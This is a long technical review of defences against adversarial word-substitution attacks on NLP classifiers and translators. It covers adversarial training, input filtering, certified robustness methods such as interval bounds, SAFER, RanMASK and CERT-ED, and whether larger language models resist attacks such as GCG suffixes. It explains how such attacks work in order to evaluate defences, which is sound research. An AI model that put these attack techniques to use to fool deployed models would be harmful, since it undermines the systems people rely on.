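When Yoo and Qi took the candidates from a masked language model instead, clean accuracy fell to 93.05% and 83.80%. They suspect that many of those substitutions changed the meaning. If "good" becomes "bad" in a training review that keeps its positive label, the model is trained on a mislabelled example.

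Yoo and Qi also tested the A2T-trained BERT on TextFooler examples that had fooled the ordinary BERT. It classified 93.96% of the IMDB examples correctly, but a new TextFooler attack on the A2T-trained model succeeded 66.0% of the time. A defence can therefore do well on stored adversarial examples and still fail against an attacker who can query the defended model.

### Training in the embedding space

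Searching over words is slow because each swap is all or nothing. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, searched over small shifts δ of the text's embeddings X instead:

min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(θ, X + δ, y) ]

A few gradient steps approximate this maximum well. Each step needs a backward pass, which can also produce the parameter gradient with almost no extra computation. FreeLB averages these parameter gradients over all the steps and then updates the model once.

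Zhu and colleagues wanted to improve results on ordinary text rather than security, and their method raised BERT's average GLUE score from 78.3 to 79.4. They describe their attack as strictly stronger than one that swaps words, because it can produce embeddings that match no word. But this holds only if ε is large enough for the search to reach the embeddings of synonyms, which may be some distance from that of the original word.

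Two other methods use the synonyms to define the search region. The convex hull of a word's synonyms contains every weighted average of their embeddings:

v = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_Tv_T, with every w_j ≥ 0 and the weights adding up to 1

The gradient example used invented embeddings of (1.0, 1.0) for "tedious", (1.2, 0.9) for "tiresome" and (1.5, 0.6) for "slow". Averaging them with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 gives the point (1.16, 0.89). The hull is the triangle with the three embeddings as its corners, so it includes all three words and little else.

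Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (DNE), draw the weights at random and then use gradient steps to move the point to where the loss is higher. DNE also draws random points when it classifies a new text, and averages the predictions. An attacker may already have replaced the original word, in which case DNE can only draw from the hull around the substitute. To prepare the model for this, Zhou and colleagues include synonyms of synonyms in the training region, which they say slightly lowers clean accuracy.

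Dong and colleagues' method, ASCC, finds the weights by gradient ascent alone. It penalises spreading the weight over many words, which keeps the point close to a real substitution. On IMDB, an LSTM's accuracy under the genetic attack rose from 1.0% to 79.0%, while its clean accuracy fell from 88.5% to 82.5%. BERT's accuracy under attack rose from 16.4% to 70.2%, but its clean accuracy fell from 92.2% to 77.5%, so it made nearly three times as many errors on ordinary reviews. If all errors are equally serious, the defence is worth using with BERT only when attackers have altered more than about 21% of the incoming reviews.

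FreeLB does not require knowing the attacker's candidate set. DNE and ASCC require a synonym list for each word, and a substitute missing from the list may lie outside the region the model trained on. Dong and colleagues used the same list for the attack and the defence.

### A benchmark with common rules

Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, tested eleven defences for BERT under the same rules:

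- An attack may try at most 50 candidates per word.
- It may change at most 30% of the words in an AG News text and 10% in an IMDB review.
- The altered text must have a similarity score of at least 0.84 under the Universal Sentence Encoder.
- The number of queries may not exceed 50 times the number of words in the text.
- Defences may not use the attacker's synonym list. The attackers had counter-fitted embeddings and the defenders had ordinary GloVe embeddings, though the two lists still overlapped a lot.

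The attacks were TextFooler, BERT-Attack and TextBugger, another greedy method. The table gives clean and after-attack accuracy for eight of the defences. "Added texts" means adding attacked texts to the training data. PGD is the standard multi-step method that FreeLB modifies. SAFER and RanMASK classify many randomly altered copies of a text and combine the results. This approach can also support a proof of robustness.

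| Defence | AG News, clean | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, BERT-Attack | IMDB, clean | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 19.1% | 27.2% | 92.1% | 10.3% | 5.8% |
| Added texts | 94.4% | 38.6% | 42.9% | 91.9% | 19.0% | 7.4% |
| PGD | 94.7% | 24.8% | 39.4% | 93.2% | 26.0% | 21.0% |
| FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 43.9% | 93.0% | 29.4% | 21.7% |
| DNE | 93.9% | 28.7% | 42.4% | 90.4% | 28.0% | 27.0% |
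| ASCC | 92.3% | 28.2% | 32.7% | 87.8% | 19.4% | 11.0% |
| SAFER | 94.3% | 31.8% | 39.3% | 91.5% | 39.5% | 38.5% |
| RanMASK | 91.7% | 37.9% | 49.5% | 92.3% | 22.0% | 36.0% |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 41.8% | 93.2% | 45.3% | 39.9% |

FreeLB++, Li and colleagues' own method, came first against all three attacks on IMDB, with SAFER second. On AG News it came first by a wide margin against TextFooler and TextBugger, but seventh out of eleven against BERT-Attack, where RanMASK did best. Even on IMDB, TextFooler changed the prediction for 51% of the reviews that FreeLB++ had classified correctly.

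The method is FreeLB with more gradient steps and no limit on the size of δ. Each step has a fixed length, so the number of steps determines how far the search can go. When Li and colleagues raised the limit from 0.01 to 1 on AG News, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 30.5% to 45.8% for FreeLB and from 21.8% to 45.2% for PGD. So the original limit was too small for the search to find strong attacks, and most of the improvement comes from raising it rather than from anything specific to FreeLB.

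The ranking is also less fair than it looks, because Li and colleagues chose the number of steps for FreeLB++ on these datasets but took the other methods' settings from the original papers, some of which were not about security. PGD scored 24.8% in the main comparison but could reach 45.2% with a different setting.

The rule against sharing synonym lists substantially affected measured accuracy. When Li and colleagues gave the defences the attacker's list, accuracy under TextFooler on AG News rose from 28.7% to 44.9% for DNE, from 28.2% to 39.0% for ASCC, and from 31.8% to 46.6% for SAFER. They consider sharing the list unrealistic because a defender can't choose the attacker's words.

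Changing the test conditions can affect results more than any defence does. BERT with ASCC had 70.2% accuracy on attacked IMDB reviews in Dong and colleagues' test but 19.4% under TextFooler in the benchmark. The attack, the candidate list and the training settings all differed, so neither figure is wrong. Under the strict constraints that Morris and colleagues derived from human ratings, TextFooler succeeded on only 13.9% of IMDB reviews against a BERT with no defence. That result looks far better than the 51% for FreeLB++ only because the strict attack had so few words to choose from. A defence's score is meaningful only when compared with that of an undefended model under the same attack.

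### Training translators on altered sentences

A translation model generates each word from the source sentence and the words it has already generated. Ordinary training always gives the decoder the correct earlier words from the reference translation, so the decoder isn't trained to continue after a mistake.

Cheng, Jiang and Macherey (2019), in *Robust Neural Machine Translation with Doubly Adversarial Inputs*, altered both inputs:

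1. They pick source words at random and take ten likely replacements for each from a language model. They choose the one whose embedding lies most nearly in the direction that raises the translation loss.
2. They use the translator's attention weights, which link source words to target words, to find the parts of the translation that the altered source words affect.
3. They replace some of those words in the decoder's input in a similar way, with candidates from both a language model and the translator.
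4. They train the model to produce the original reference from the two altered inputs, alongside ordinary training.

Generating the altered inputs added at most 20% to training time. BLEU on unaltered text rose by an average of 2.25 points across six Chinese–English test collections, and from 28.40 to 30.01 on English–German for the larger of two Transformers.

For one of the Chinese collections, Cheng and colleagues also replaced random source words with words close to them in the embedding space:

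| Source words replaced | Ordinary Transformer | Trained on altered inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 44.59 | 46.95 |
| 5% | 41.54 | 44.20 |
| 10% | 38.84 | 41.71 |
| 15% | 35.71 | 39.89 |

The advantage grew from 2.4 to 4.2 points, so the training helped with altered text. But the replacements were random, and nobody searched for the ones that would most damage the new model. The test also scores the output against the reference for the original sentence, so a model can score higher by ignoring a replacement that changed the meaning.

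The training has the same flaw, because a language model proposes words that fit the sentence but needn't be synonyms. Cheng and colleagues' opening example changes "he" to "she" in a Chinese sentence. If that substitution occurred in training, the reference translation would still contain "he", and the model would learn to mistranslate the pronoun. Training of this kind could therefore make a translator more overstable while making it less oversensitive.

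Most of the gain on ordinary text came from altering the decoder's inputs. Training the language models alongside the translator gave a BLEU score of 45.08. Altering only the source sentences gave 45.23, altering only the decoder inputs gave 46.26, and altering both gave 46.95.

Replacing single words can also break up phrases. In *PAEG*, Wan, Yang and colleagues (2022) give the example of "hot dog" becoming "warm dog". Their method replaces the whole phrase, for instance with "sausage rolls". It combines BERT's candidates for the individual words and keeps only combinations that appear in a phrase dictionary. It also attacks the words with the largest gradients instead of random ones.

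An ordinary Transformer averaged 41.09 BLEU on Chinese–English, compared with 42.60 for Cheng and colleagues' method and 43.46 for PAEG. PAEG's score fell to 41.96 when Wan and colleagues replaced single words instead of phrases and also left out training in the reverse direction. Its lead grew as they added more random noise or synonym swaps to the source sentences, until so many words were wrong that both methods failed. They did not test the trained model against an attack that searches for damaging substitutions either.

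Making altered sentences for every language would be expensive, so it would help if robustness carried over from one language to another. Pan, Supryadi and Xiong (2023), in *Is Robustness Transferable across Languages in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation?*, added random word errors to the French side of a model's training data and left the other languages alone. The errors included swapped, missing, extra and replaced words. These are BLEU scores for translation into English:

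| Source language | Clean text, ordinary training | Noisy text, ordinary training | Noisy text, noise in French training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 41.9 | 27.1 | 34.8 |
| German | 36.5 | 25.3 | 26.9 |
| Spanish | 42.2 | 29.4 | 32.3 |
| Italian | 39.2 | 27.0 | 29.2 |

Some robustness carried over, but much less than French gained. German recovered only 1.6 of the 11.2 points it had lost. However, the French score on clean text fell to 40.3, while the German, Spanish and Italian scores stayed within half a point of their earlier values.

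Pan and colleagues conclude that robustness to word errors transfers better between distant languages, because a second model improved by 23.0% on Japanese and 17.1% on Chinese. Those percentages are high partly because the starting scores were low. In BLEU points, the average gain was only slightly larger for Japanese, Arabic and Chinese (2.7) than for the three European languages (2.2).

### Filtering the input

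A filter can sometimes protect a model without retraining, which is expensive for large models. Mozes and colleagues found that attacks replace common words with rarer ones, and used this to build a detector called FGWS. It replaces each word below a chosen frequency with its most common near-synonym, then compares the model's predictions for the two versions. If confidence in the original prediction drops by more than a set threshold, FGWS flags the text as an attack. Lowering this threshold catches more attacks but also flags more unaltered texts that contain unusual words.

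An attacker who knows about FGWS can avoid rare words. Mozes and colleagues found that this restriction made the attacks they tested much weaker. But BERT-Attack already uses mostly common words, so FGWS would probably leave most of its substitutes in place.

*Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2019) describes a synonym encoder that sits in front of the model and gives all the words in a cluster of synonyms the same code. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022), the clusters come from distances between word embeddings. Because words in the same cluster share a code, swapping them does not change the prediction, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. The attacker must instead find a substitute in a different cluster, and masked language models propose many words that no synonym list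 contains.

Large clusters give more protection but lose more information. If "good" is grouped with "decent", and "decent" with "passable", the model can no longer tell "good" from "passable". Dong and colleagues tested the extreme case, in which all words linked by a chain of substitutes share one cluster. Accuracy on IMDB was 71.3% both with and without an attack, compared with ASCC's 82.5% on clean text and 79.0% under attack.

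Wang and Wang also thought fixed codes too restrictive, and used random synonyms instead. Their method replaces a random share of the words, both during training and in every text it classifies. Under the PWWS attack, an LSTM's accuracy on IMDB rose from 26.3% to 82.2%, while clean accuracy fell only from 88.8% to 87.0%.

This is a strong result for such a simple method, but the random swaps may have disrupted the attack as much as they strengthened the model. PWWS compares small differences in the model's confidence, and the swaps change that confidence from query to query even when the text stays the same. An attacker who knew this could send each text several times and average the scores. Dong and colleagues found that training on random substitutions, without random swaps at prediction time, did 46.0% (presumably percentage points) worse than ASCC under the genetic attack.

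Voting can hide the model's confidence even more effectively. Suppose a system classifies 100 random variants of a review and reports the share of votes for each label. A word swap that lowers the average confidence in "negative" from 0.95 to 0.80 may not change any votes, so a score-based attacker sees no progress and gives up. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, SAFER had 31.8% accuracy under TextFooler on AG News when it averaged the models' scores, but 78.6% when it counted votes. They recommend averaging for fair comparisons because the extra 47 points come mainly from withholding information. A hard-label attack, which needs no scores, would test voting better, but the benchmark did not include one.

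*Lexicon-Based Random Substitute and Word-Variant Voting Models for Detecting Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2025) extends random substitution by replacing words with random ones from a list drawn from the dataset, whether or not they are synonyms.

The system classifies several such variants and combines the results. It correctly labelled 83.7% of texts altered by PWWS, TextFooler and BAE, compared with 75.66% for an earlier method that votes over random synonyms. Combining both methods with FGWS raised the figure to 93.17%.

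However, the attacks had targeted undefended models, and the defences only had to classify the resulting texts. Texts from attacks like TextFooler often fool a model only narrowly, so almost any further change may flip the label back, which would explain why even unrelated words help. The A2T-trained BERT did equally well on old TextFooler texts, with 93.96% accuracy, but a new attack against it still succeeded two times out of three.

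## Proving that no allowed substitution works

When an attack fails, the model may be robust, or the attack may have missed a combination that works. There are too many combinations to find out by searching. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019), Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues calculated that the median IMDB review has 10³¹ versions under their list of allowed substitutions, and that one review has 10²⁷¹. A certificate is a proof that no combination of allowed substitutions changes the prediction on a given text, so it covers all of these versions at once.

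Certified accuracy is the share of test texts that a model classifies correctly and for which the proof succeeds. True robust accuracy is the share that the model classifies correctly in every allowed version. It lies between the model's certified accuracy and its accuracy under any one attack.

A proof needs a fixed set of allowed substitutions. In the original genetic attack, changing one word could affect which replacements a language model permitted for other words. Jia and colleagues instead fixed the candidates for each position in advance, using up to eight neighbours in the counter-fitted embeddings.

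Giving all linked synonyms one shared code would also provide a guarantee, but with these candidates it would merge 19,122 words of a 50,000-word vocabulary, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

### Interval bound propagation

Jia and colleagues used a method from image recognition called interval bound propagation. It computes a range for every number inside the network, wide enough to include every allowed version of the text. For the j-th number in a word's embedding, the range runs from the lowest to the highest value among the word and its substitutes:

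l_j = min φ(w)_j and u_j = max φ(w)_j, over all w in S(x)

where S(x) contains the word x and its substitutes, and φ(w) is the embedding of w. Together these ranges form a box around the embeddings.

The invented embeddings used earlier were (1.0, 1.0) for "tedious", (1.2, 0.9) for "tiresome" and (1.5, 0.6) for "slow". The box around them runs from 1.0 to 1.5 in the first dimension and from 0.6 to 1.0 in the second. Its area is about 13 times that of the triangle with the three words as its corners, and it includes points such as (1.5, 1.0) that are far from all three words.

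Now suppose that the text is "tedious thriller", that "thriller" has the embedding (0.2, 0.5), and that its only substitute is "chiller" at (0.4, 0.3). A one-layer classifier multiplies the four numbers by fixed weights, adds them up and subtracts 2. It labels the text negative if the result is above zero. To find the lowest possible result, take the bottom of the range where the weight is positive and the top where it is negative:

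| Input | Range | Weight | Lowest contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "tedious", first number | 1.0 to 1.5 | 1 | 1.0 |
| "tedious", second number | 0.6 to 1.0 | 2 | 1.2 |
| "thriller", first number | 0.2 to 0.4 | −1 | −0.4 |
| "thriller", second number | 0.3 to 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 |

The contributions add up to 2.1, so the score is at least 0.1 and all six versions of the text must be classified as negative. The original text scores 1.3, and the lowest score among the six versions is 0.6, for "slow chiller". If the classifier subtracted 2.3 instead of 2, "slow chiller" would still score 0.3, but the lower bound would be −0.2 and the proof would fail. A failed proof therefore doesn't show that an attack exists.

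In a deeper network, the ranges from one layer become the inputs to the next. For a function that always rises, such as the sigmoid, the program finds the output range by applying the function to both ends of the input range. LSTMs and attention layers also multiply two numbers together, and the smallest and largest possible results are among the four products of the ends of their ranges. At the last layer, the program checks whether the correct label still has the highest score in the worst case.

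The bounds loosen with depth because the method treats the numbers in a layer as independent even when they come from the same word. Suppose each layer turns two numbers a and b into a + b and a − b. After two layers, the outputs are 2a and 2b. If a and b lie between −1 and 1, the outputs must lie between −2 and 2. But the method computes a range of −2 to 2 after one layer and −4 to 4 after two, which is twice as wide as necessary. Every further pair of layers doubles this ratio, so after 12 layers the ranges would be 64 times as wide as necessary. When *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) tried the method on BERT, the bounds were too loose to use.

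Even a shallow network needs special training. Jia and colleagues minimised a mixture of the ordinary loss and the highest loss that the bounds allow. They started with tiny boxes and enlarged them to full size during training. They also trained an extra layer that rearranges the embeddings so that each word's substitutes fit in a tighter box. Without this layer, a convolutional network never got above 52.2% certified accuracy on their development reviews.

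These are the results for that type of network on IMDB, with certified and attacked accuracy measured on 1,000 test reviews:

| Training | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under genetic attack | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1% | 7.9% | 89% |
| Random substitutions added to the data | 0.3% | 35.2% | – |
| Interval bounds | 74.2% | 75.0% | 81% |

For the network trained with interval bounds, the true robust accuracy on these reviews is between 74.2% and 75.0%, so a better attack could lower the measured 75.0% by at most 0.8 points. For the network trained on random substitutions, it is between 0.3% and 35.2%. Certifying the 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the genetic attack took over three hours.

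Certified training lowered clean accuracy by eight points. The certified network reached only 86% accuracy on its own training reviews, and making it larger didn't help. An LSTM trained the same way reached 63.0% certified accuracy. Jia and colleagues suspect that its bounds are looser because it processes a review word by word, which requires a very long chain of computations.

### Bounds from slopes and curvature

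Bouri and colleagues bound the output through its derivatives instead of through ranges for every layer. Let M_j be the steepest slope that an output F can have with respect to input number j, and T_jk the largest second derivative with respect to j and k. If a substitution changes input number j by δ_j, they prove that

|F(x′) − F(x)| ≤ Σ_j M_j |δ_j| + ½ Σ_jk T_jk |δ_j| |δ_k|

Their method, S-GBT, adds the sizes of M and T to the training loss, which trains the network so that its output changes less when its input changes. They derive formulas only for LSTMs and convolutional networks.

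The inequality is true, but M already limits the slope at every point between the two texts, so the first sum is a valid bound by itself and adding the second can only loosen it. If penalising curvature helps, it must do so by changing what the network learns.

The paper's "certified robust accuracy" is also not certified accuracy as defined above. Bouri and colleagues ran three attacks on 1,000 texts that the model had already classified correctly and counted how many it still got right. On Yahoo questions sorted into ten topics, their convolutional network kept the right label for 90.7% of these texts under a particle swarm attack. Its clean accuracy was only 63.3%, so that amounts to about 57% of all texts. An ordinary network had 72.6% clean accuracy and almost no resistance to the attack, so the training clearly helps, but these results don't prove that the model resists attacks that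 weren't tested.

### SAFER and the overlap of synonym sets

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) avoided the problem of depth by certifying the result of a vote. It makes many copies of a text, replaces the words in each copy at random, classifies them and returns the most common label. This is a form of randomized smoothing, which researchers first developed for images.

Each word x has two sets. The attacker may replace it with any word in S(x), its synonyms. The defender draws random replacements from a larger set P(x), which includes x itself. Let g(X, c) be the probability that the model gives label c to a random copy of the text X. The proof depends on how much P(x) overlaps with the corresponding set for the attacker's word, in the worst case:

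o(x) = min over x′ in S(x) of |P(x) ∩ P(x′)| / |P(x)|

If a word and its synonyms always have sets of the same size, then for every label c and every text X′ that the attacker can make from X,

|g(X′, c) − g(X, c)| ≤ q, where q = 1 − o(x₁) · o(x₂) · … · o(x_L)

The product runs over all L words of the text. If the attacker may change only R words, it runs over the R words with the smallest overlaps.

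The theorem holds because X and X′ can produce many of the same random copies. The product of the overlaps is the smallest share of copies that they can have in common. Those copies get the same label whichever text they came from, so only the remaining share, q, can change the vote. In the worst case, the correct label loses q and its nearest rival gains q. The prediction is therefore safe if the correct label y leads every other label c by more than 2q:

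g(X, y) − g(X, c) > 2q

In an example with invented figures, only three words in the earlier review, "The plot was dull and predictable", have synonyms, and every set P has 100 words. The set for the worst synonym shares 98 words with the set for "plot", 95 for "dull" and 90 for "predictable". The product is 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.838, so q is 0.162. If the model labels 4,400 of 5,000 random copies negative, the lead is 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76, well above 2q = 0.324.

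The 5,000 copies are only a sample, so the program subtracts a margin for sampling error, about 0.046 for two labels and 99% confidence. The lead still exceeds 2q by 0.39, so the program certifies the review.

Long reviews are harder. With 100 words that each have an overlap of 0.99, the product is only 0.37, and even a unanimous vote would not be enough. Most words therefore need complete overlap. Ye and colleagues built P(x) from words that chains of synonyms link to x, keeping the K closest. If fewer than K words belong to the chain, P(x) contains all of them, and so does the set for each synonym, which makes the overlap exactly 1. A larger K produces more complete overlaps but also stranger copies, as their results for a convolutional network on IMDB show:

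| K | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47% | 65.58% |
| 50 | 88.48% | 77.32% |
| 100 | 88.09% | 81.16% |
| 250 | 84.83% | 79.98% |
| 1,000 | 67.54% | 65.13% |

In the same test, the method of Jia and colleagues reached 79.74%, so SAFER's lead on this type of network was small. SAFER's main advantage is that it also works with BERT, which reached 87.35% certified accuracy. Without a defense, BERT's accuracy was 91% on clean text and 20.1% under TextFooler's attack. Results were much worse on Amazon reviews with five possible labels, where the convolutional network's certified accuracy was 24.92%, compared with 14.00% for interval bounds.

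SAFER needs no access to the model's structure because the proof compares sets of texts. It uses the model only to label random copies, so the model can have any number of layers and take characters or pieces of words as input. Interval bounds require the weights and a formula for each kind of layer. Ye and colleagues also prove that their bound is the tightest possible from the vote shares alone, since some classifier with the same shares would reach it. The main drawback is that each review requires thousands of model runs.

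### Masking words

SAFER's proof assumes that the defender knows the attacker's synonym list. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, removed this assumption with RanMASK, which hides random words instead of replacing them. If a masked copy hides every changed word, nobody can tell whether it came from the original or the altered text.

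For a text of h words with k left visible, the probability that at least one of d changed words is visible is

Δ = 1 − C(h − d, k) / C(h, k)

where C(h, k) is the number of ways to choose k words out of h. The correct label's share of the vote, p, can fall by at most βΔ. Here β is the probability that the model gives the correct label to a copy of the original text in which at least one of the d positions is visible. The prediction is safe if p − βΔ is above one half.

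In a 40-word text with four words visible and five changed, Δ is 0.43. If β is 1, the safest assumption, p must be above 0.93. Zeng and colleagues set β equal to p, which lowers the requirement to about 0.87. They justify this by averaging over random positions, but β may be higher at the positions an attacker chooses. Their certificates are therefore estimates rather than strict proofs.

On AG News, RoBERTa with 90% of the words hidden had 91.1% accuracy, and more than half of the test items were certified against changes to any five words. With 40% hidden, accuracy was 96.2%, but the median certificate covered only one word. Hiding words reduced accuracy much more on the film reviews in SST-2. Certificates for two words required hiding 70% of the text, which cut accuracy from 92.4% to 83.3%, and with 90% hidden the model did no better than chance. If "love" is the only word in a review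 that expresses an opinion, most copies with words hidden at these rates contain no opinion.

A deeper problem is that arbitrary changes to a review can reverse its meaning. A one-word certificate for "The film is good" would prove that the model also labels "The film is bad" positive. On short reviews, such a certificate can prove the overstability that Jia and Liang described. The problem matters less when classifying news by topic, because a news item usually contains many words that indicate its topic. *RobustMask* (2025) applies the same masking idea to models that rank documents.

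### Insertions, deletions and changes of order

Inserting a single word takes a text outside every certificate described so far. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-CRS*, extended randomized smoothing to four kinds of change, each with its own kind of random noise:

- **Substitution:** random synonyms, with closer ones more likely.
- **Reordering:** random shuffling of words within groups.
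- **Insertion:** shuffling of the whole text, plus random noise added to the embeddings.
- **Deletion:** shuffling of the whole text, plus blanking of random words.

The proofs limit how far the text may move. For reordering with groups of λ words, for instance, the prediction is safe as long as the distances that all the words move add up to no more than

λ · (p_A − p_B)

where p_A and p_B are the vote shares of the top two labels. These are certified accuracies for BERT on IMDB, with the lowest of three noise levels:

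| Change | SAFER | Text-CRS |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | 86.4% | 89.6% |
| Reordering | – | 92.2% |
| Insertion | – | 90.8% |
| Deletion | – | 91.4% |

These figures are close to the 91.52% clean accuracy of an ordinary BERT. But the paper doesn't report how large a change they cover, and its graphs show that certified accuracy falls as the permitted change grows.

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) point out in *CERT-ED* that Text-CRS can't guarantee robustness to even one arbitrary edit in a text of more than two words. Inserting a word at the front of a text with n positions moves the other n − 1 words by one place each, and the proof treats the new word as having moved n − 1 places from the end. The reordering formula therefore gives a total of 2(n − 1), which is above the highest possible limit, n, when n is more than two. Text-CRS can still certify some insertions, such as a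 word near the end whose embedding is close to that of the padding or word it displaces.

The paper's headline claim of a 64% improvement over earlier methods is also misleading, because Zhang and colleagues averaged certified accuracy over five attacks and gave SAFER a zero for the four it wasn't designed to cover. On texts altered by TextFooler, Text-CRS averaged 88.0% and SAFER averaged 86.5%.

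CERT-ED handles edits more directly by deleting random words from each copy. If it deletes each word with probability 0.9, two edited words both disappear from 81% of the copies. At most 19% of the vote can then change, so the top label needs a lead of 38 points. The same calculation covers any mix of insertions, deletions and substitutions.

With this setting on IMDB, RoBERTa's median certificate covered two edits. Its clean accuracy was 88.26%, compared with 93.47% without the defence. Huang and colleagues also ran RanMASK for comparison, and it had a median of two words and a clean accuracy of 86.87%. Two edits are few for a 231-word review, given that TextFooler changed about thirteen words per review to fool BERT.

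### Limits of the guarantee

Certificates based on synonyms cover only the words in the defender's table. This helps explain why SAFER certified most IMDB reviews with BERT but fell below 40% accuracy under TextFooler and BERT-Attack in Li and colleagues' benchmark, where the attackers had a different synonym list. The benchmark also averaged the model's scores, while the proof applies to counting votes. Ye and colleagues acknowledge the limited coverage and suggest adding an "unknown word" marker to every synonym set, but they didn't test this.

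Adding more words to the table creates the opposite problem, because some of them will change the meaning. For example, a model certified against PWWS's swap of "funny" for "laughable" must give "funny as hell" and "laughable as hell" the same label. The proof would be correct even though the model would be wrong about one of them. Certified accuracy assumes that the original label is right for every allowed version, so its value depends on how well the table's substitutions preserve that label.

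A system in use may also receive text that someone has already altered with allowed substitutions. If the list allows each substitution to be reversed, a certificate for the received text also covers the original, so both must have the same predicted label. The certificate doesn't show that this label is correct.

No published certificate against word substitutions seems to exist for translation. Jia and colleagues left open whether interval bounds could be useful for a model that generates a sequence of words. The bounds would loosen with each word generated. Voting might fail because 5,000 altered copies of a sentence could produce 5,000 different translations, with no majority.

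It is also unclear what such a proof should guarantee. A sentiment label should stay the same when "film" is changed to "movie", but a translation may change. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes certificates for language models that delete random tokens from the input, but the certificates depend on a detector's output, which is also a label.

A narrower guarantee should be possible for translation, because SAFER's theorem applies to any question with a fixed set of answers. A program could translate thousands of randomly altered copies of a sentence, check whether each translation contains "not", and certify the majority answer. The guarantee would cover only that majority answer, so the translation a user reads could still be wrong.

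## Whether large language models are harder to fool

Researchers tested nearly all of these defences and certificates on BERT, RoBERTa or smaller networks. The large language models that now classify reviews or translate text have many more parameters and far more training text than BERT. They also usually get their task as a written instruction instead of through training on labelled examples, and they may write out some reasoning before they answer. Any of these differences could make them harder to fool. LBA succeeded less often against a mini variant of GPT-4o than against BERT or LLaMA 2 (7B), but those models differ in several ways, so the gap doesn't show which difference mattered.

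### Size

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) compared models from Pythia, a family of open language models that learned from the same text and differ in little except size. The models ranged from 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters. The researchers replaced each model's output layer with a classifier and trained it on 20,000 labelled examples per task.

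Their main attack, GCG, adds ten tokens to the end of a text. Like the search for universal triggers, it uses gradients to choose the tokens, but it chooses them separately for each text. On IMDB it succeeded almost every time against the 7.6-million-parameter model and less than 20% of the time against the 12-billion-parameter one.

Larger models were not reliably more robust on other tasks. On spam detection, the attack succeeded more often against a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no apparent difference when the task was to judge whether the first word of a text is longer than the second. Among Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the larger ones were somewhat more robust on IMDB but not on spam.

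Appended tokens, however, leave the whole review intact and are meant to outweigh it, whereas a synonym attack weakens the evidence in the review itself. A large model might learn to disregard gibberish at the end of a review and still depend too much on the word "dull". Howe and colleagues do cite a 2024 study by Yang and co-authors in which larger models were somewhat more robust to a substitution attack.

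In *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025) used BAE to replace words in 285 exam questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with the replacements chosen to fool Llama-3.2-11B-Vision. That model's accuracy fell from 69% to 52%. On the same altered questions, the 3B model fell from 59% to 51% and the 1B model from 45% to 42%. These results show no clear effect of size, although Dubrovsky and colleagues suggest that larger models may sometimes be more sensitive. When the replacements were chosen to fool the 3B model instead, that model fell from 59% to 42%, the same 17-point loss as the 11B model.

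### Adversarial training and the cost of attacks

Howe and colleagues also trained their classifiers on attacked texts. In each round, they attacked the current model, added 200 of the resulting texts to a pool, and trained on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and from clean data. After five rounds, GCG's success rate on several tasks had fallen from above 90% to below 20%. With more rounds, it fell below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation in total, because each round took more.

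The protection from this training depended on where the attacker put the tokens. Pythia spam filters trained on GCG endings also resisted BEAST, a weaker attack that adds tokens in the same place. When the tokens appeared 90% of the way through the message, the larger models kept most of their protection and the smaller ones kept less. When the tokens came at the start, no model was reliably protected. If moving the tokens is enough to defeat this training, the training probably wouldn't protect a model against replaced words.

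To compare attack with defence, Howe and colleagues measured how much computation GCG needed for a 2% success rate after different amounts of adversarial training. If D is the computation spent on training and A the computation the attack needs, the relationship is roughly

A ∝ Dˢ

On the spam task, s was below 1 for every size of Pythia model, so the attacker gains when both sides double their compute. If s were 0.5, for example, a defender who used four times as much compute would force the attacker to use only twice as much.

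The curves for larger models favoured the defender more. Howe and colleagues suggest that, if this trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model could eventually take more compute than defending it. That is a long extrapolation from spam filters with at most 12 billion parameters. The exponent also does not reflect one of the defender's advantages, which is that the defender trains the model once, while the attacker has to run GCG again for every text.

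### Broader training and misspelled translations

For translation, the clearest improvement is in handling typing errors. Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, put errors into 10% to 100% of the words in test sentences and measured how far COMET scores fell. They fitted a straight line to the losses, and its slope gives the number of points, on a scale of 0 to 100, that a model would lose if every word contained an error.

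The table gives their results for English to French. OPUS is a small model trained only for this language pair, and TowerInstruct is a language model tuned for translation.

| Model | Parameters | COMET on clean text | Loss, swapped letters | Loss, neighbouring keys | Loss, doubled letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 233 million | 87.74 | 71.02 | 73.35 | 47.42 |
| NLLB | 3.3 billion | 88.11 | 21.81 | 25.07 | 3.60 |
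| TowerInstruct v0.1 | 7 billion | 88.79 | 18.70 | 27.13 | 2.88 |
| GPT-3.5 (gpt-3.5-turbo-1106) | Unknown | 88.83 | 4.46 | 8.17 | 1.32 |

All four models translate clean text about equally well, but based on the fitted lines, swapping letters in a tenth of the words would lower OPUS's score by about seven points and GPT-3.5's by less than half a point.

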